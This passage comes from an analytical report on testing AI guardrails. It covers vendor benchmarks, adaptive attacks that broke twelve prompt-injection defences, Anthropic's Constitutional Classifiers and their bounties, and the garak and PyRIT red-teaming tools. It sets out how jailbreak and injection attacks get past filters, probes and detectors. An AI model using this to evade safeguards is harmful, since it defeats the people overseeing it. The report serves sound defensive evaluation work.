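The researchers sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, the public benchmark that Young also used. They chose jailbreaks that human evaluators had already judged successful. They used the same language model on every platform and set every filter to its strictest level. To test the output filters separately, they turned the input filters off.

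| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter | Harmful answers that passed the output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 5 |
| Platform 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 1 |
| Platform 3 | 114 of 123 (92%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) | 6 |

Platform 3's input filter stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2's, a difference well within chance, but it also blocked 125 more harmless prompts. A test without harmless prompts would have ranked it first. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were maths questions. The strict settings probably contributed to these false alarms, so in normal use the platform might block far fewer harmless prompts, but it might also block fewer jailbreaks.

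Unit 42's figures for Platform 1 contain an error. The researchers count 65 jailbreaks as blocked and 51 as missed, which adds up to 116, but the test used 123. The input filter blocked 53% of the jailbreaks if the first count is correct, or 59% if the second is. Either way, Platform 1 blocked a far smaller share than the other two platforms.

The model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks when the input filters were off. That left 14 for the output filters, which stopped 9 on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3. Most of the jailbreaks that the input filters blocked would therefore have failed anyway, at least with this model.

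The same problem affects F5's 98.36% block rate. An attack counts as blocked even if the model would have refused it anyway, and an attack that passes the guardrail may still fail because the model refuses it. A customer therefore can't work out from the block rate alone how many harmful answers the product prevents. To find out, a tester would have to run the same attacks with the guardrail on and off, and count the harmful answers each time.

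### The NSS Labs paper

In March 2026, the cybersecurity testing company NSS Labs published a two-part paper, written with F5, AWS and Microsoft, on how to evaluate AI security products. The paper does not score any products. According to F5's *Setting the standard* (2026), the first part covers the risks of AI systems, including attacks on inputs, data leaks and agents with too much authority. The second part gives buyers questions for vendors, warning signs and quantitative criteria. According to an F5 press release, the paper recommends independent adversarial tests and attention to how systems behave under stress or after a failure.

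F5, AWS and Microsoft all sell guardrails. They know a lot about how these products fail in use, but they have an interest in criteria that their own products can meet.

In its 18 March article about the paper, F5 concedes that there are no "broadly accepted, rigorous standards" for evaluating whether AI security controls work. Five days later, it advertised its score of 98.36%. F5's *Third-party testing* lists the NSS Labs paper alongside the SecureIQLab reports as if it were another test result.

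### Who pays for product tests

| Work | Who paid | Products tested | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of F5 AI Guardrails | Apparently F5 | One | None reported |
| AI firewall plan by SecureIQLab | SecureIQLab | 18 considered, no results found | Eight scenarios |
| Web firewall test by SecureIQLab | SecureIQLab | 12 | 1,487 |
| Cloud platform comparison by Unit 42 | Apparently Palo Alto Networks | Three, unnamed | 1,000 |
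| NSS Labs paper, as described by F5 | Not disclosed | None | None |

A vendor that commissions a private test can usually decide whether to publish the result, so buyers are more likely to see good scores than bad ones, even if the laboratory works honestly. Unit 42 has a different conflict of interest, because its parent company sells products that compete with the cloud platforms' filters. It published enough detail for readers to find its counting error, but it did not name the platforms, so buyers cannot use the comparison to choose between them.

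SecureIQLab funds its own tests, but under the AI firewall plan, vendors can buy the rights to use their results in marketing. A vendor has more reason to buy them after a good result, so the laboratory has an interest in producing some results that vendors want to advertise.

Vendors can describe test results far less cautiously than the laboratory does. In its *SECUREIQLAB REPORT*, Palo Alto Networks says it "crushed" its nearest rival by almost 20 points in SecureIQLab's cloud firewall test. It gives its security score as 99.07%, but SecureIQLab announced 98.5% as the highest score. The two figures may come from different calculations.

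SecureIQLab also publishes poor results. Its lowest security score in the cloud firewall test was 36.3%, and six of the 12 web firewalls scored zero on one type of connection. But under the AI firewall test plan, vendors can ask to withdraw after seeing their preliminary results, until the dispute period ends. The laboratory accepts a request only if the product is out of scope or not generally available, or if it decides that publication would not serve the public interest. It would then list the product as "Tested, not published". Buyers should check for that label when the comparison appears, because the unpublished score could be poor.

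## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

Unit 42's comparison was a static test, so it can't show how the three platforms would fare against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of the twelve, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published the paper at USENIX Security 2026, an academic conference.

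### The defences and their developers' claims

Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, such as a retrieved document, so that the model can tell it from instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model further on examples of attacks, so they are not strictly guardrails. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that check text for attacks.

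The remaining two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats failure to do so as a sign of attack. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, it attributes them to injected text.

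The MetaSecAlign paper had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks while reading emails and files that contain an attacker's text. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that Data Sentinel detected almost all attacks, even some that its developers had adapted to it.

### What the attackers could know and spend

Nasr and colleagues tested all twelve defences with software that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. For four of the defences, they also further trained the attacking model on its results and gave it access to the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Only the tests of RPO included a technique that needs access to the target model's internal calculations.

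The researchers attacked the eight defences tested on AgentDojo with a search program that could make up to 800 queries per scenario. When the target was a filter, the program received the filter's verdict and its confidence score, which an outside attacker usually wouldn't see. The researchers checked every success by hand, because the program sometimes raised its own score without achieving the attacker's goal.

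They also held a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was running.

### Results, with and without a defence

The software beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case, RPO in up to 98% of cases and MetaSecAlign in 96%. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform a task other than the assigned one with over 80% accuracy, about the same accuracy as an undefended model. The table gives the AgentDojo results for defences that an operator can add to an existing model. The first three columns of figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

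| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
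| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. A filter that blocks so much harmless text would be hard to sell, and loosening it would probably let more attacks through.

Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, even though Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. That is a large difference for 80 scenarios, although the researchers warn that results vary a lot between runs of the search. They believe a bigger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but they did not test this.

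Combining defences helped only a little. MetaSecAlign is a model, so the researchers could add each of the other seven defences to it. The search still succeeded in 64% to 99% of scenarios.

### Why the original tests misled

Developers had mostly tested their defences in one of two ways. Some used a fixed set of attack strings, often the same kind they had used to build the defence. Others ran an attack program from earlier research, with a small budget and without adapting it to the defence. Either method shows that a defence stops the attacks tried, but readers took the results as evidence about attackers in general.

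Fixed attacks can reveal little about a defence, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against the model, even without a defence, so any defence added to it would have had a 0% attack success rate. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues say that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompt-based defences, but that figure comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist injection. With Spotlighting on Gemini, the rate was 28%.

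A developer's own adaptive test can also be too weak, because the developer has to try hard to break the defence and has an obvious reason not to. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in a 2020 study broke thirteen defences for image classifiers that had already gone through adaptive testing.

The two sets of figures also count different things, because a fixed attack gets one attempt at each scenario, while the search gets up to 800 and needs only one success. Some of the rise from near zero to 90% therefore comes from repeated attempts, and the study does not separate this from the effect of adapting.

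### People against software

Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with an automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of them made separate attempts and the search ran once per scenario. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

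The 100% also doesn't measure how often a human attempt worked. With Spotlighting in place, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 0.4% against one setting of GPT-5 Mini. For three combinations of model and defence, the published rate rounds to 0.0%, so if participants broke those too, they needed more than 2,000 submissions per success.

Some attack success rates were higher with a defence than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% with no defence. These rates are a poor measure of what a defence adds, because participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge and could reuse what had worked elsewhere. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model easier to attack.

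### Eight defences for agents

An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result with different methods. It tested eight defences on 100 cases of indirect prompt injection. The defences included three detectors, several changes to the prompt, automatic paraphrasing of outside text, and extra training. For each defence, attacks optimised against it succeeded in more than half of the cases. Protect AI's detector, which Nasr and colleagues also tested, caught 61% of the original attacks but at most 10% of the optimised ones.

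The study is weaker evidence about commercial systems because Zhan and colleagues used two small open models and gave the attacker full access to the internals of both model and defence, which customers of closed models do not have. On the agent built with Llama 3, the original attacks succeeded in only 9% of cases even without a defence, so a stronger attack, rather than any flaw in the defences, may explain much of the rise to over 50%. The researchers also did not measure how the defences affected normal use.

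### Fifteen rounds instead of one

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested current general models with ordinary instructions and no special defences. In each of 945 contests, one model attacked another in one of 21 scenarios, such as trying to extract a secret password or get a paper accepted with forged authority. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the earlier replies, while the defender began each round with no memory of the previous ones.

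| Defending model | Succeeded in round 1 | Succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to save on computing costs. In an earlier abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

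The rise alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 rounds would give 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%, close to Gemini's 16.8%. To test whether adapting helped, Jain and colleagues ran a separate comparison on three scenarios, with 15 attempts per contest. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not see them won none of 36.

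The researchers also resent the successful attack sequences, which worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against a different one. A fixed test set of attacks that worked on older models can therefore make a new model look safe when nobody has tried to attack it specifically.

Both main studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 100% of AgentDojo scenarios, but Jain and colleagues' attackers beat Gemini in only 16.8% of contests. The studies used different scenarios, attack methods and numbers of attempts, so neither figure measures the model alone.

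### Could an ordinary attacker do this?

An operator could fairly object that most attackers have neither 800 attempts nor a description of the defence. Operators can also limit queries, ban accounts and read their logs, and the twelve-defence study doesn't test any of these measures. An attack that needs 200 attempts may fail if the operator closes the account after ten.

Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the design and have ample computing power, so that a defence doesn't depend on attackers lacking either. The researchers accept a defence as secure if breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but not if a few days on rented processors would be enough.

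This rebuts a developer's claim that a defence prevents attacks. An operator who only wants fewer successful attacks needs to know how hard the defence is to break, and Nasr and colleagues themselves say filters can usefully block unsophisticated attackers.

The paper's own figures suggest that a successful search often takes few queries. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Closing an account after ten failures would have stopped at least half of the successful searches, but only if the operator noticed every failure and the attacker couldn't open another account.

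Keeping MELON's design secret didn't protect it much either. On a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about how MELON works, and in 95% with the full design.

Ma and colleagues tested a much less privileged attacker, who doesn't know which defence is running, has a small budget, and sees only how often an injection succeeds. An attacker who diverts payments could learn this rate by counting the payments that arrive. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. That is well below the 71% on Gemini in the twelve-defence study, though the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained than when the user had specified the action.

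Query limits matter less if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download an open filter and test attacks against it without appearing in the operator's logs. Practising on a different model is less useful, judging by the 12% transfer rate that Jain and colleagues found. They also found that defenders who remembered earlier rounds lost 31.5% of contests, compared with 57.4% for those who started afresh. An operator who links a user's attempts may benefit similarly, unless the attacker can appear as a new user each time. A deployed filter, such as the one Anthropic has exposed to paid attackers for months, provides better evidence on this than a laboratory search.

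### Defences the twelve did not include

Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such an agent was guaranteed to fail because the injected text arrived too late to add an action. They note that this design suits only some tasks. So their result doesn't show that every kind of defence fails. Whether any finite set of guardrails could stop all attacks is a separate, theoretical question.

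Deterministic rules on tool use have also done better than filters so far. Ma and colleagues examined five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Only Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, remained effective against adapted attacks.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But they tried only one hand-written attack pattern on one small model. They also warn that developers have tested most defences of this kind only against fixed attacks, which is how developers had tested most of the twelve.

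### What a credible robustness claim would need

A developer who claims that a defence is robust should report how the attack success rate changes with the number of attempts, because readers can't work this out from the rate for one attempt. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for its Claude Opus 4.5 model under adaptive attack in coding tasks: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the repeated-attempts formula would give 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The reported rate after 100 is much lower, probably because some tasks resist most attacks, but it is still 13 times the rate for a single attempt.

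The report should also state what the attackers knew about the defence, what feedback they received after each attempt, and whether the system remembered earlier attempts. It should give the results of equally strong attacks on the same system without the defence. Otherwise a developer could credit the defence with the underlying model's own resistance, as with the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini.

Evaluations should report a defence's effect on legitimate users alongside the attack results. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations often overlook both this effect and the way attackers adapt. Averages can also hide serious weaknesses. Jain and colleagues found similar overall rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but when they repeated the password scenario with 60 contests for each model, attackers beat Claude 30 times and GPT-5.4 six times.

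Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers spend time attacking their own defence by hand and make it easy for outsiders to do the same. They would give the human testers full details of the defence, which their own competition did not do. Even then, they say, a test can show only that a serious attempt to break the defence failed. The number of people, hours and queries that went into the attempt is therefore part of the result.

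## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the people paid to break them

The twelve-defence study was done in a laboratory, but Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack a guardrail it uses in its own products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the guardrail as a pair of guard models that stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since published results for several versions, including a prototype too strict to sell and a successor that adds about 1% to computing costs.

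### From a written list to a filter

The classifiers' "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content they should allow and block. The published example for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma's team gives the list to a model that hasn't been trained to refuse, and the model writes questions in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The team then translates and paraphrases these examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds ordinary harmless questions so that the classifiers don't learn to block all chemistry. When the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples, whereas Meta's red team labelled the training data for Llama Guard by hand.

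The input classifier checks the prompt and can block it before Claude answers. It also blocks requests for an encoded answer, because the output classifier checks only the answer and might not be able to decode it.

The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If any estimate passes a threshold, the software permanently stops the answer. To match this, late in training the classifier's score at each token is the highest probability it has given so far.

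Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of their testers' prompts with and without the classifiers. Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% of the prompts with only its safety training, 2% with the input classifier, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The 14% rate is probably that low because the testers disguised their questions so heavily that even a version of Claude without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%.

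### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic tested the prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report security faults. HackerOne, which runs such programmes, helped organise it. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, of whom 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the active participants spent a total of 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

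The testers received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system. To earn the full $15,000, a tester needed one jailbreak that answered all ten, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A language model graded the answers against a list of key facts. None of the 113 reports met this standard, though Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial results.

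The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractical. Anthropic concedes that the prototype needed a lot of computing power but gives no figure.

One report did seem to answer all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens. Excluding the report is fair if the aim is to judge the classifier, but an attacker would still have had the answers.

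Sharma and colleagues then built a version that required less computation, using a smaller model, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It increased computation by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. These figures are for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. A version covering all four kinds of weapon had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

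Anthropic tested the version that uses less compute only against software-generated jailbreaks, whose success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The paper's summary reports this version's 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals close to the thousands of hours of human testing, but the human testers attacked a different version.

### One week of public attack

People first attacked a more practical version in a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. The number of participants may be too low, since a chart in the post shows 339 people passing the first of the eight levels, which would leave out anyone who failed it.

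Each of the eight levels was a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the next two. One, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, whose prompt had to include parts of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

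The post doesn't report how much the demonstration system increased refusals or computation. Anthropic later attributed the 0.38-point increase in refusals and the 23.7% increase in computation to this generation of classifiers, so those figures probably apply to the demonstration at least roughly.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and fix faults. The grader sometimes refused to grade a submission, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes.

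Anthropic tested an updated version in another bug bounty before public release, as it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It began using the classifiers on its most capable models in May 2025.

### Why the successor costs less

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the original design. Some attacks split a forbidden request into pieces that each looked harmless. Others produced answers that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. The classifiers then needed 50% more computation, because a larger model had to read every answer.

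To reduce computation, Anthropic had a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a better one. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each leads to another check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the low-compute classifier is a linear probe. While Claude writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It averages its scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate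 classifier.

When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage, which combined the scores of the probe and an exchange classifier with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1%.

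### Four rounds of testing

Cunningham and colleagues report on bounties for breaking four systems, including their own implementation of the original design. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 and was highest for the last two systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that drew out answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

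| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight | Share of traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

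Cunningham and colleagues don't give the number of participants. They estimate total hours only for the final system, at 1,736.

Testers had spent thousands of hours on the prototype without breaking it, but they found four attacks that got this version of the original design to answer all eight questions. They reported taking an average of 27 hours each. The questions and rewards had changed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the prototype's strength probably came from refusing nearly half of all traffic.

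Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals in the first paper, which amounted to about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain because the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence of improvement. The public demonstration produced one in about 3,700 hours, and at that rate 1,736 hours would produce none about 63% of the time. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent. They may also understate the newer systems' robustness, because testers in the last two rounds received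 sample questions with their grading criteria, which improved their reports. The reduction in computation is much better established.

### "No universal jailbreak" and "no jailbreak"

When Anthropic announced the prototype's results, the programmer Simon Willison objected to the choice of goal. He wrote that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. Testers did find such jailbreaks. In nine reports, the model answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

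Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they worry mainly about people without scientific training, who would need reliable help with many steps. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If building a weapon took ten independent steps that each required such an answer, an attacker with a 60% chance at each step would complete all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). But attackers can look up missing steps elsewhere or make do with partial answers, and a trained chemist might need only one. The argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks is therefore much stronger for novices than for experts.

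The meaning of "universal" also varies. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain, yet report that nobody found one because no attack answered all eight questions. By their definition, the high-risk vulnerability in the final system and the nine reports on the prototype could count as universal.

Sharma and colleagues believe many of those nine were less useful than their scores suggest. Some testers had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others had obtained very long answers that happened to include many of the grader's key facts. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions.

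Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. When Cunningham and colleagues used jailbreaks to disguise the questions and answers, it scored 32% with one method and 49% with another. A novice might not notice the errors. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues warn.

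### The price of a break

A bounty measures how long its participants take to break a system. On the final system, the tester who found the high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, while all testers together spent 1,736. The 30-hour figure is closer to the time a skilled attacker would need, but nobody can identify that person beforehand. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from its inventor may need only minutes to reuse it.

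The rewards affect who takes part. By its own estimates of the hours, Anthropic paid about $20 per hour of testing in the prototype bounty and $15 in the public demonstration. Few security professionals would work at that rate unless they expected to win a large prize or were curious.

Test results for the two-stage system without a probe depended on who did the testing. An earlier abstract, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that no attack on this system got answers to all eight questions as detailed as those of an undefended model. The full paper says in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in February 2026 what it believes to be the first successful automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers. It says it works with AI companies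 to improve their defences in response to the jailbreaks it finds.

Government testers may have advantages over bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers the classifiers' scores and says that long collaborations uncover more complex faults. These testers' successes show that a break is possible, but not how much effort an outsider would need.

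Results also depend on which questions are chosen. In the prototype bounty, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) limits the current bounty to biology, so its results provide little evidence of how well the classifiers work on chemical weapons.

A bounty also misses jailbreaks that their finders prefer to use or sell. Anthropic hires firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks, and by February 2026 those firms had found no universal ones. The company concedes that the firms may have failed to get into the places where people trade jailbreaks. Bounty participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even repaired jailbreaks. This keeps dangerous methods out of circulation, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's count.

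### The classifiers in service

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers the first nine months of use. An average of more than 100 testers were active each month, seeking rewards of up to $45,000 (the bounty's terms, dated March, set the maximum at $35,000). Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that was publicly available in that period. In 2025 it had expected highly effective ones to be public on at most 10–20% of days.

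Testers found jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. The fixes took longer than it had hoped, which weakens its argument that quick fixes would make a real attack harder than the public demonstration. In May 2025, Anthropic also planned to find jailbreaks by running more powerful classifiers on stored conversations. By February 2026, it had given this lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on.

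Some people use Claude without these classifiers. The *Risk Report* lists up to 10,000 exemptions for one life sciences company, US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a later Anthropic report disclosed that the classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. A bounty couldn't have found this, because its testers attack a system with the classifiers switched on.

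In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic risk from releasing the model remains low given the company's current safeguards. That judgement covers the model's abilities and all its safeguards together, so it doesn't measure the classifiers.

Anthropic has also extended the approach to cyberattacks. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, says Claude Opus 5 uses a probe followed by a classifier, as in the final system above. For Claude Fable 5, another 2026 model, Anthropic set the cyber classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and made that margin wider than for earlier models. Anthropic gives no false positive rate, so customers can't tell how much legitimate security work the classifiers block.

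With Fable 5, Anthropic also published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. The scale would let bounty organizers report the severity of a narrow jailbreak, not just that nobody found a universal one. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for how easily attackers can obtain it, even though a well-funded group could pay for that work. Assessors can raise the final level when the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

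## Automated red-teaming and the models that grade it

In Anthropic's first bounty, people wrote the attacks and a language model graded the answers. Automated red-teaming tools use software for both, which makes it practical to repeat a test after every update. The grader matters as much as the attacks, because its mistakes directly affect the reported rate of successful attacks.

### From a goal to a percentage

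These tools all run roughly the same loop. They take a forbidden goal, generate a prompt meant to achieve it, send the prompt to the target, grade the reply and report the share of attempts that succeeded. Some also use the grade to improve the next prompt.

NVIDIA's free scanner garak attacks models using modules called probes. According to garak's *Vulnerability probes*, each probe tests for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts. Because a model's replies vary, garak collects several for each prompt. A grader, which garak calls a detector, then scores every reply, and by default a score of 0.5 or more counts as a successful attack.

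PyRIT, which Microsoft (2024) released as an open framework, provides components that testers combine. Datasets supply the goals, converters alter the prompts, for example by translating them or placing the text in an image, and a scorer grades the replies. The target can also be something other than a chatbot. To test indirect prompt injection, PyRIT can put text in a storage account that another system reads later.

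### Which attacks adapt

garak's project page advertises "static, dynamic, and adaptive probes", but some probes with adaptive-sounding names use fixed lists. One example is TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In its full form, one model writes attack prompts and another ranks them, so that the software can discard the weak ones and refine the rest. This needs two models besides the target, and garak leaves it off by default. The version that is on by default sends prompts that TAP generated earlier. A probe called AdaptiveAttacks also combines a stored template with stored text and does no searching, as garak's documentation states.

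Both default probes are therefore static tests. Jain and colleagues found that attacks that work on one model usually fail on another, so these probes may reveal little about a newer model.

Another default garak probe writes its attacks during the run, using a small model that converses with the target to elicit toxic text. garak's developers selected this model's training data with the same detector that grades the target's replies. The attacker and grader therefore share a definition of toxicity and probably the same blind spots.

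In PyRIT, whether an attack adapts to the target's replies depends on its type. A single-turn attack sends a prepared prompt, possibly after converting it. Multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo work towards the forbidden goal over several messages and can adjust each message to the last reply.

### How the tools grade a reply

The simplest graders look for keywords. The main grader for garak's TAP and AdaptiveAttacks probes searches for phrases that ChatGPT used when refusing requests. If it finds none, garak counts the attack as a success. A reply that is gibberish, changes the subject or refuses using different phrases can therefore count as a jailbreak.

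Other graders are trained classifiers or general language models that follow written instructions. PyRIT's scorers either return a true-or-false verdict on whether an attack achieved its objective or rate the harm on a scale. Microsoft (2026) explains that a "True" verdict ends a multi-turn attack immediately. A false positive therefore adds a false success to the report and stops the attack before it can find a real one.

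Both projects check their graders against labelled replies. Microsoft measures how closely its scorers agree with people, though an older Microsoft page, *Scorer Evaluations*, marks this check as optional. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by F1 and calls any score above 0.8 "excellent". But garak's developers have not evaluated every detector, and language models supplied some of the labels.
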